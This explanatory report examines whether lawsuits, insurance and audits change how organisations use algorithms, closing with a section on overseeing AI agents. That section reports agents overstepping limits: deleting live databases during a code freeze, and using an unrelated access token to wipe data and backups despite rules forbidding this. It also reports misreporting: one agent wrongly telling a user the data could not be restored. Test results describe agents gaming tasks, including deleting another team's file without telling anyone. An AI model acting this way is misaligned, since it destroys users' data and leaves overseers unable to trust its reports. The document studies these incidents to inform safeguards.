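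Every federal appeals circuit accepts that a city can be liable if its police department fails to investigate citizens' complaints. Schwartz (2025) argues in *Monell's Untapped Potential* that ignoring allegations in lawsuits against officers should count in the same way. If courts agreed, a department could no longer protect itself by ignoring these allegations, which would partly answer McGregor's worry that liability discourages organisations from keeping records. The change would most help future plaintiffs in places like Detroit, which had already faced a lawsuit, but it would not apply to departments with no earlier lawsuits.

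### What a written policy does

Reno's lack of a policy helped Killinger sue the city, because the officer could say he was following the city's custom. Florence, Kentucky, reportedly did have a written policy, and Osorio's lawsuit there is against the detective, according to ID Tech. The two cases differ in other ways, but the contrast shows how a written rule can protect a city, because the city can say it had forbidden what the officer did.

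A plaintiff can try to overcome that protection by proving that officers routinely ignored the rule and that their superiors allowed it, but this requires records from many other cases, and the department holds those records. A city that writes a policy and never checks whether officers follow it can therefore reduce its legal risk without reducing wrongful arrests.

Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that warnings fail even when officers obey them, because a face recognition match can taint the next step, such as a lineup. Woodruff's arrest in Detroit supports this. A policy is more likely to prevent harm if it specifies what evidence an officer needs for a warrant and someone outside the investigation refuses requests that lack it.

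Lawsuits against one police department seem to have had little effect on others. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* includes seven arrests between February 2023 and August 2025, all after Williams sued Detroit in 2021. Detroit's department was responsible for one of them. Six departments that Williams had not sued were responsible for the others, in Reno, Jacksonville Beach, Phoenix, New York, Fargo and Orlando. If only the department that is sued learns from a lawsuit, every other department can cause the same harm once before it learns.

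Reno's neighbour Sparks introduced facial recognition to catch shoplifters during the public backlash over the Reno case, according to The Nevada Independent's *Sparks is using facial recognition to fight shoplifting*. Whether Sparks repeats Reno's mistake depends on whether it trains its officers to find other evidence before an arrest, which the Reno officer now says he would do.

### Whether malpractice claims make medicine safer

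The effects of lawsuits against police are hard to study because departments keep poor records. The evidence from medicine is better, since American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times and hospitals record what happens to patients. If the threat of lawsuits makes care safer, care should become less safe in states that weaken that threat.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and concluded that greater malpractice liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with legal risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. Among 12 studies of other measures, such as complications and patient satisfaction, five found a significant link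 in some of their analyses.

Zabinski and Black (2022) found the opposite in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They compared five states that limited damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not change their laws. They measured preventable complications in hospital with a standard set of patient safety indicators. Safety gradually got worse in the five states after the limits took effect.

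The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Most hospital deaths are not due to mistakes, so even a real improvement in safety may barely change the death rate. Suppose 2% of patients die, and better care could have prevented one in 20 of those deaths. If legal pressure prevented a tenth of the avoidable deaths, the death rate would fall from 2% to 1.99%, which few studies could detect. A study that counted only preventable events would show a 10% fall. But hospitals identify complications from billing codes, and changes in how they record complications can look like changes in safety.

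The studies also tested different changes in the law. A limit on damages caps what a patient can win without changing what a doctor has to do. It may hardly alter a doctor's incentives, because malpractice insurers usually pay the damages and most doctors' premiums depend more on their speciality and location than on their own record. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in quality after limits on damages, but quality seemed to improve where states began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care.

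Fifteen imprecise studies that find no effect don't outweigh one good study that finds one. But the one good study here covers only five states in one period, and its result needs to be replicated elsewhere. The evidence gives some reason to think that malpractice law can improve safety, and more reason to doubt that changing the size of payouts alone does much.

American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims and turned what they learned into routine practice. In the mid-1980s they began to review insurers' files on closed claims. They found that many of the worst injuries happened because patients weren't getting enough oxygen, and that better monitoring could often have revealed the problem in time. The profession adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and some insurers charged less to anaesthetists who followed them. Deaths and severe claims fell, though new monitors were becoming available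 anyway, so the study of claims doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Invented citations in court filings

Cases in which lawyers cite court decisions invented by AI are an unusually clear test of whether penalties deter people. Language models can produce a convincing case name, date and quotation for a decision that doesn't exist. The opposing lawyer and the judge both have reason to look it up, so one of them will probably find out. The lawyer who signed the filing is responsible for it and often pays the penalty personally. The judge usually explains the sanction in a public decision that other lawyers can read.

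The problem of lawyers citing cases invented by AI became famous in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in Mata v. Avianca. The lawyers said they had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. Lawyers who later made the same mistake had much less excuse, but the number of incidents kept growing. Researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material held about 500 decisions in November 2025 and passed 1,000 in the first half of 2026.

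Penalties for false citations have become more severe. In May 2025 two law firms had to pay about $31,000 in Lacey v. State Farm. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a prison case, Johnson v. Dunn, and referred them to the bar. The judge reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite. In early 2026 a judge in New York entered judgment against a client in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue because the client's lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations despite warnings.

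The Alabama judge may be right, but a rising number of cases doesn't prove it, because far more people now use AI to write legal documents, and opponents and judges have become better at spotting material it has invented. Many of the people in the database also represented themselves, so they have no licence to lose and probably don't read decisions about legal ethics.

Another possibility is that sanctions stop the people who receive them from reoffending, but new offenders keep replacing them. The best evidence would be the share of sanctioned lawyers who reoffend, compared with similar lawyers whom no court has sanctioned. The lawyer in Flycatcher continued after a warning, but one case isn't enough to tell how common that is. Nor is the total number of cases, because it mixes first offences with repeats. If few sanctioned lawyers reoffend, courts should concentrate on warning lawyers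 who haven't been sanctioned. If many do, the penalties are too weak or the lawyers still don't understand how to check their work.

For a lawyer who thinks only about money, the risk may still seem worth taking. Suppose checking the citations in a document takes an hour worth $300, and one unchecked document in 1,000 leads to a $5,000 fine. Skipping the check saves $300 and costs an average of $5 in fines. Checking would save money only if the fine exceeded $300,000. Losing a client or a licence can bring the cost closer to that figure, but only for lawyers who expect to get caught.

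Before a document reaches a judge, a database search could also identify citations to cases that don't exist. This check is cheap and doesn't rely on a lawyer noticing the error. It would catch invented cases more reliably than real cases that the AI has misdescribed, so somebody still has to read the cases cited.

The Alabama case also shows that a written policy can protect an employer. The law firm had told its lawyers not to use AI for legal research without approval and checks. The judge punished the lawyers who were responsible but not the firm.

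### How insurers treat AI

Insurance can weaken deterrence because it pays for harm that an organisation would otherwise pay for itself. But insurers also want to avoid claims, and they can demand safeguards before offering cover. *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport, 2017) describes insurers that supply American police departments with training and model policies, inspect their practices and threaten to withdraw cover. This pressure mainly affects smaller places, because large cities usually pay their own claims and have no outside insurer.

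Some insurers' first response to AI has been to limit what they cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Berkley had drafted a particularly broad exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

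Verisk's exclusions would probably not affect most of the systems behind the police and benefits cases, because software that matches faces or averages incomes doesn't generate content. They matter more for chatbots and AI agents built from language models.

An insurance policy that excludes harms caused by AI leaves the deployer to pay the whole cost, which could encourage caution. But the exclusion can also leave victims with nothing if the deployer can't pay, and it removes the insurer's reason to check the deployer's safeguards. Insurers worry especially that one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, so they couldn't spread the risk across customers the way fire insurers spread it across buildings.

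A few insurers test the AI systems they cover. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model before covering it and can pay out if performance later falls well below the original level. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, requires AI agents to meet its own safety standard before it arranges cover. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has offered performance guarantees for AI systems since 2018 and examines each system first.

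These arrangements are too new to show whether they reduce harm. Companies that volunteer for testing may already be the most careful, and insurers have few past losses to base a fair price on. A performance guarantee also protects the customer who bought the software, who may not be the person the software harms. A benefits agency could buy accurate software and still use it to stop payments before anyone has checked the claim.

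### Money and court-ordered changes

A payment compensates the victim but leaves the organisation to decide what, if anything, to change. Courts can order changes, but American law makes such orders hard to obtain. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a man whom police had choked could not seek an order against chokeholds, because he had not shown that officers were likely to choke him again. Robert Dillon is suing in Florida for changes in police policy as well as money, according to the ACLU of Florida. He lives five hours from the town whose police obtained the warrant for his arrest, so he may struggle to show that they are likely to have him arrested again.

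A settlement can avoid this obstacle, because the parties can agree to changes that a court might not have ordered. Detroit's agreement with Williams specified what evidence detectives need and let a court enforce the terms, and searches fell sharply afterwards. The federal government can also sue police departments over a pattern of misconduct and settle through a consent decree, a court-supervised reform agreement. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017) found that departments under these decrees had modestly fewer civil rights lawsuits than would otherwise be expected. This could be because misconduct fell or because residents had found another way to complain.

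With Robodebt, too, the change in practice came with a court ruling, before the government agreed to either of the large settlements.

Liability has changed practice most clearly when someone turned a claim into a specific new procedure and had the power to enforce it. Anaesthetists did this through professional standards, Detroit through a settlement, and some small police departments because their insurers insisted. Payouts alone have a weaker record, because taxpayers or insurers often cover them years later. But the prospect of a payout can still make an organisation negotiate. Detroit might never have accepted new rules if Williams had been unable to sue for damages.

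## Whether audits change what organisations do

An auditor can look for faults before anyone complains, whereas a lawsuit needs a victim who knows about the harm. Audits can also cover decisions that the people affected could never have challenged. Whether the organisation fixes a fault that an audit finds may depend on who does the audit, who sees the result and what happens if the result is bad.

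An organisation that audits itself knows its own systems but can limit what it looks for, as the Dutch student finance agency DUO did. An external auditor may be no tougher if the organisation chooses and pays them, as employers do under New York's Local Law 144. Some audits stay internal, like Detroit's review of its old facial recognition warrants, while others go to parliament and the press. The consequences of a bad result range from a private report to a criminal case.

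### Feedback to doctors

The best evidence on audits comes from outside AI, where researchers have compared people or places randomly chosen for an audit with others that were not. In health care, "audit and feedback" means measuring how closely professionals follow recommended practice and then showing them the results. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, covers 292 randomised trials in its latest review of the practice, *Audit and feedback*. Most of the trials looked at doctors' prescribing and test-ordering.

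The typical gain from audit and feedback was small. Across 177 trials that compared it with a control group, the median result was a rise of 2.7 percentage points in how often professionals did what was recommended. If doctors had been prescribing correctly for 60 patients in every 100, they would now do so for about 63. A quarter of the results showed no gain or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. An average that gave larger trials more weight was 6.2 points.

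Gains were larger where practice had been poor to begin with. They were also larger when the feedback covered the individual's own work, compared it with that of top performers, came through a respected colleague and included a plan for improvement. Most of the evidence for these patterns comes from comparing trials that also differed in other ways. Evidence from trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback supports only comparing people with their peers and helping them identify and act on the most important problems.

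The reviewers were surprised to find that repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* reports that an earlier Cochrane review of 140 trials had linked repetition to larger gains. Researchers may repeat feedback most often where a problem is hard to fix, so the smaller gains don't show that an organisation should audit only once.

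Audits of software could produce larger gains than audits of doctors, because a developer can correct a program once for everybody, while doctors have to remember what an audit taught them with each new patient. This holds only if the fault is in the software and the developer agrees to fix it.

### Random audits of Brazilian towns

Doctors in these trials mostly received information and support. Brazil's federal government tried something harsher, sending auditors to examine how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the lottery picked some municipalities more than once. Researchers could then compare corruption in municipalities that had been audited before with corruption in those being audited for the first time.

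Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. Using a model, they attributed most of the reduction to mayors' fear of prosecution and similar penalties, rather than of punishment by voters. In the incentive formula, the audits seem to have worked by raising d, the chance that someone faces consequences for the harm.

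The same audits had much less effect on the officials who work under the politicians. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found that only management practices improved, and that this lasted four years and happened only in highly corrupt municipalities. They call this surprising because corrupt officials, like corrupt politicians, could face severe penalties. Similarly, an audit that frightens a minister may leave a benefits office working much as before. Corruption also differs from most harms in AI cases because the people responsible know what they are doing, so an audit can deter them without telling them anything new.

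### Naming companies in public

In early 2018 an audit called Gender Shades showed that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photo made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on photos of members of parliament from African and European countries. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

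| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same audit and tested their own products, but in August their error rates were still in the range the audit had found at the named companies. Police departments that nobody had sued were similarly slow to learn from the Williams case.

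The comparison is weaker than the Brazilian one. It covers five companies, and the researchers chose which to name. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have improved too. The named companies also knew which photos to expect in a second test and may have improved less on other faces. *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) says that the real-world impact of such audits is still hard to understand.

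IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its feature for predicting gender.

### Dutch algorithms that failed an audit

Governments also audit the algorithms they use. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) describes tests of one algorithm at each of nine organisations. The auditors chose algorithms that affected many people or carried high risks, so the six-in-nine failure rate doesn't describe Dutch government algorithms in general.

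Some of the failures were in ordinary computer security. Six of the organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Other failures concerned the algorithms' results. The National Office for Identity Data used outsourced software to judge passport photos and could not itself check whether the judgements were right. The police did not check their Crime Anticipation System (CAS) for bias. CAS divided neighbourhoods into 125-metre squares and predicted where crimes were likely, using past incidents and the number of known suspects who lived nearby.

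The Court of Audit can recommend changes to ministers, and the minister for digital affairs promised to act. But the auditors called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The justice minister disputed this in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house. She pointed out that the auditors had rated 23 of the safeguards for CAS as effective, and said that in most other cases the police had taken precautions but not documented them well enough.

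The police kept using CAS for another three and a half years, until 1 December 2025. A later justice minister explained in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026) that the system no longer met current standards and that its benefits did not justify the effort to repair it. He also admitted that its exact value to police work had been unclear. The decision to stop using CAS followed a new internal quality programme that the police had begun in about autumn 2024.

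The 2022 audit may have contributed to that programme, but the delay makes it hard to give the audit most of the credit. The Court of Audit had also asked a different question, whether the police controlled the system's risks, which invites single-loop corrections such as better documentation. The police withdrew CAS after weighing its purpose against the cost of fixing it.

There appears to be no public retest of the other five algorithms that failed. In October 2022 the government promised an impact analysis of the migration algorithm, but questioned why the auditors considered a simple search tool risky.

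In 2026, four years after criticising the police for not checking one algorithm for bias, auditors found a related gap in another. This system, iTrechter, analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras, looking for patterns that may indicate crime. The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found in its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* (2026) that the police controlled most of iTrechter's risks well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each search profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police did not track what iTrechter's alerts led to. They had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, according to the court's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026).

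### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check algorithm much sooner, after testing it on real welfare applications. The city began designing it in 2019 to choose which new applications investigators should examine. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

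Officials knew about the childcare benefits scandal and set out to avoid another. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes their safeguards. The city used a model whose reasoning people can inspect and gave it 15 characteristics of each applicant, leaving out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It consulted privacy officials, the consultancy Deloitte and a council that represents welfare recipients. It also measured the caseworkers' own bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with software.

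Amsterdam first ran its welfare fraud model on past applications, where mistakes could not affect the applicants. Figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* show that the results depended on the measure of fairness.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
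| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

Applicants without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch citizens were wrong. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the chance of being wrongly flagged by changing how much weight the model gave to different people's past cases. The gap between nationalities on that measure nearly closed, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did a gap between parents and other applicants. When groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making a model fairer on one of these measures makes it less fair on another.

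In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers usually did and was no better at choosing whom to flag. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely than others.

Lighthouse Reports traces the excess flags to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had needed investigation. Caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city could have corrected for that difference by raising the score that triggered a flag, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

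### Whether Amsterdam was right to stop

Amsterdam acted on what its test had shown, which HMRC failed to do with its travel-data pilot. The team knew from the start that it would have to cancel the project if it could not correct the bias. Earlier scandals had given the city the knowledge and the motive to act. Groot Wassink told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm.

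Some of the people who built Smart Check think the city gave up too early. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The pilot's small size gives this view some support. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, which is 22% more. The significance test for hiring gaps gives a z of about 1.7, below the 1.96 threshold. With these invented numbers, the bias against women could have been due to chance.

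Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says they did not, in which case the city could compare the model only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

Stopping also meant that caseworkers did the screening again, although the city's own figures had shown their screening to be biased against women and Dutch citizens. The city promised a report on human bias but has postponed it several times. The Netherlands Court of Audit noticed a similar drawback when the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

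Others think the city should never have tried. The council of welfare recipients wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights. It also considered screening everyone disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to judging people by what others with similar characteristics had done. He also warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to groups such as migrant women in particular neighbourhoods.

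More testing could answer de Koning's side of the argument. The city could have raised the threshold and run the model alongside caseworkers without letting its results affect anyone, as it had done with past applications. No test result would satisfy people who object to profiling itself, although their objection also applies to caseworkers who act on suspicion. Council member Anke van der Vliet accepted that it does, saying her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

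### Registers and impact assessments

Some governments ask agencies to list their algorithms publicly, or to assess the likely effects on people before using them. These measures are not audits, but they could help an auditor decide where to look. In October 2024, the Dutch Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Only 5% of them, about 22, were in the public register, and agencies had not properly assessed the risks of around half, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). More recently, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* that responsible use was advancing but that organisations still differed widely.

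A system can be listed in the register without the public learning much about its faults. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* states that the police carried out a human rights impact assessment and reviewed the risks every year. It calls the system justified because it "provides important information for the police". The entry doesn't mention that CAS failed the 2022 audit. The register did record the withdrawal of CAS in December 2025, but a member of parliament questioned the minister about it only in February 2026, two days after a newspaper reported it.

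Agencies can also skip an assessment that the law requires. The police had to assess how iTrechter affects privacy because they use it to process personal data on a large scale. The Court of Audit found in 2026 that they had not done so, and the system was still running. About half of the search profiles the auditors examined did not explicitly justify the personal data they used.

None of these Dutch cases shows a register entry or an impact assessment stopping a system by itself. CAS had an assessment and stayed in use until the police reviewed whether it was worth keeping. Amsterdam assessed Smart Check's effects on human rights and went ahead, then stopped after seeing the live results. An assessment written before a system is used can only predict harms, and the early tests of Smart Check had predicted the wrong ones. Assessments may still prevent harm by discouraging agencies from proposing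 bad systems, but public records would contain little evidence of those decisions.

### Paid auditors, narrow measures and cover

Auditors who depend on a client's fees have a reason to be lenient, and the client may have a right to keep the report private. Ferrali and Kim describe an alternative in Brazil, where the government recruits auditors on merit and sends them to a town for only two weeks, which leaves local politicians little time to win them over. The government picks the towns by lottery, so a mayor can't choose whether to face an audit.

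Payment doesn't explain every mistaken approval. Deloitte approved Smart Check, but so did the public bodies that the city consulted, and the early results had looked good. The group that refused represented the people the system would judge.

Another objection is that auditors test what is easy to measure. Amsterdam concentrated on nationality and did not look at parents. Journalists later found that the model was more likely to flag parents wrongly. But a company can dispute a general charge of unfairness more easily than a narrow finding, such as an error rate of 34.7% on a published set of photos. Auditors can keep their tests narrow and still let others look for different problems by publishing the counts behind their results. Privacy law barred Amsterdam from releasing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for eight demographic groupings.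 The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Critics also worry that organisations will use clean audits to deflect criticism. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, notes that algorithm audits have become popular but remain poorly defined, so passing one may mean something very different from passing another. De Zwart complained that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". But one of those tools, the bias test, ended the project. Officials had accepted beforehand that the project could fail its tests, so the city did not use them to deflect criticism.

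An audit certificate can go out of date even if the auditor issued it honestly. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really identify discrimination once it has occurred. If so, an auditor who approves a system before launch has to check it again after it has begun to affect people.

### Which audits lead to change

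The audits that changed something gave a specific result to somebody who could act on it. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii learned which faces their software misread, and they controlled the code. Groot Wassink had error rates from the live pilot and the authority to end it. Doctors also improved more when feedback was about their own work and included a plan. Staff can do less with a finding that their agency lacks adequate controls, and may respond only by improving the paperwork.

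A bad result also had to have consequences for that person. Brazilian mayors faced a greater risk of prosecution, the face-analysis companies received bad publicity, and Amsterdam's officials faced a likely political scandal. The Dutch police faced criticism in parliament over CAS but kept using it. Only the Brazilian study used random assignment to test an audit with serious penalties, so the importance of consequences in the AI cases is inferred from a handful of examples.

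The prospect of another audit probably matters too. Brazil's lottery could pick the same town again, and the facial analysis researchers went back to the same companies. The Netherlands Court of Audit examines three algorithms a year, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to test the 120 AI systems in regular use in 2024 once each, without going back to any that failed.

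## What the evidence implies for overseeing AI agents

Most of the systems described so far gave someone a score, a match or a recommendation, or applied one fixed rule. An AI agent carries out a multi-step task itself by operating other software, with little supervision of each step. A benefits agency could have an agent open a claim, look up the claimant's records, decide whether to stop the payment and send the letter. The best-documented agent incidents so far come from software development, where victims often post online about what happened.

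### What changes when software acts

When software only advises, a person can stop an error before it affects anyone, although the experiments on human review show that people often fail to. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone checks them. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing damage, a task of 50 actions does damage about one time in 20 (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%). Having a person approve all 50 actions would be a weak check, because people tend to miss rare errors.

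Agents can also act too fast for anyone to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a deletion by a coding agent in 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes it to junctions, which link one folder to another. A command to empty one folder can follow the link and empty the other.

Many organisations use the same few models, so one fault can recur at all of them, as it can with shared hiring software. But an agent can leave a better record than a caseworker or a detective, because software can save every instruction the agent received and every command it issued. In Robert Williams's case, it took a lawsuit to establish how a police examiner had picked him out.

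### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was trying out a Replit agent that builds software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reports that during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he did. According to heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database*, the app was only a demonstration, but the data were real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

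Replit had been using one database for previews, testing and live use, so an agent still building an app could reach the live records. Within days the company began giving each app separate databases for testing and live use. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced better tools for restoring data and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

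Separating the databases was a stronger fix than telling the agent to be careful, because it removed the agent's access to the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify a live database. But if the agent deletes a table from the test database, the live database loses that table too when the user publishes the app, so the user has to notice the deletion before publishing.

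### Similar deletions elsewhere

The lessons from Replit were public by the end of 2025. TechTarget's *3 enterprise AI horror stories for CISOs from 2025* (2025) advised companies to separate test systems from live ones, limit what agents can access and keep comprehensive backups.

In April 2026 PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem while working in PocketOS's test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The volume held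 both the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The only other backup was three months old. Customers were arriving at rental firms after their bookings had disappeared. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports 30 hours of disruption. Railway later recovered the data.

Cursor's rules and PocketOS's own rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the systems an agent connects to must block dangerous commands. Some of Crane's account relies on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards, which is weak evidence. Replit's agent, for example, was wrong about whether Lemkin could restore his data. The token's permissions are better evidence, because people can check them without asking the agent.

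Railway already had a suitable safeguard but had not applied it to commands sent by programs. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that sent the same command deleted the volume at once. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

Railway had received at least one warning before the PocketOS deletion. Probably about a month earlier, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, wrote in a forum post titled *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that an agent asked to analyse a connection error had deleted a database and a disk of backups. The thread on Railway's forum shows no replies, and the customer marked it as solved.

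More deletions followed. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. In October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent deleted a finished season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". That is fair in that somebody had given the agent access to the server, but other broadcasters can't learn from it what to change, just as an airline that blames the pilot may stop looking for other causes.

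| Date | What the agent deleted | Why it could | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lemkin's database on Replit | Testing and live use shared one database | Lemkin restored it |
| April 2026 | PocketOS's database and backups | A token allowed far more than its owner knew | Railway recovered it |
| July 2026 | A developer's database | The agent had unrestricted rights | Backups restored only part |
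| October 2026 | A finished television season | The agent had access to the production server | The backup failed, so editors had to start again from raw footage |

In all three later cases, an agent could still delete live data, nearly a year or more after Replit began to prevent this for its own customers. Railway's fix also protected only its own customers.

PocketOS didn't know what its token could do, but Railway seems to have lacked motive more than knowledge. Crane says Railway's customers had asked for years for tokens with limited permissions, and the company had already built the 48-hour delay. It extended the delay in the same week that Crane's complaint spread online. Crane was an angry customer, however, and four incidents can't show how common such deletions are. Organisations that copied Replit's fix and avoided a deletion would not have made the news.

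### What counts and tests can show

Larger collections of incidents exist, but they have the same weaknesses as older AI incident databases. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model classed 622 of them as destructive actions and rated 121 of the 3,607 as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't count how often people used agents without trouble.

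*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. METR says routine monitoring could have caught all of them, because no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. But an agent that had done so would be less likely to appear in the catalogue, and METR accepts that worse incidents may exist. Companies anonymously shared only two of the 44 cases. Most of the others came from METR's own tests or AI developers' published documents.

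Tests can compare models under the same conditions. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The worst result was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

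The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences could be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The models' ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in material an agent reads, so a deployer can't choose a safe model from one score.

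These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in real use. Gray Swan's scenarios give the agent a chance to cheat, and nobody knows how often real jobs do. A count of cheating may also include cases that do no damage, and it leaves out honest mistakes, which can do a great deal. Tests can also miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the software that reads the agents' logs may overlook some cases.

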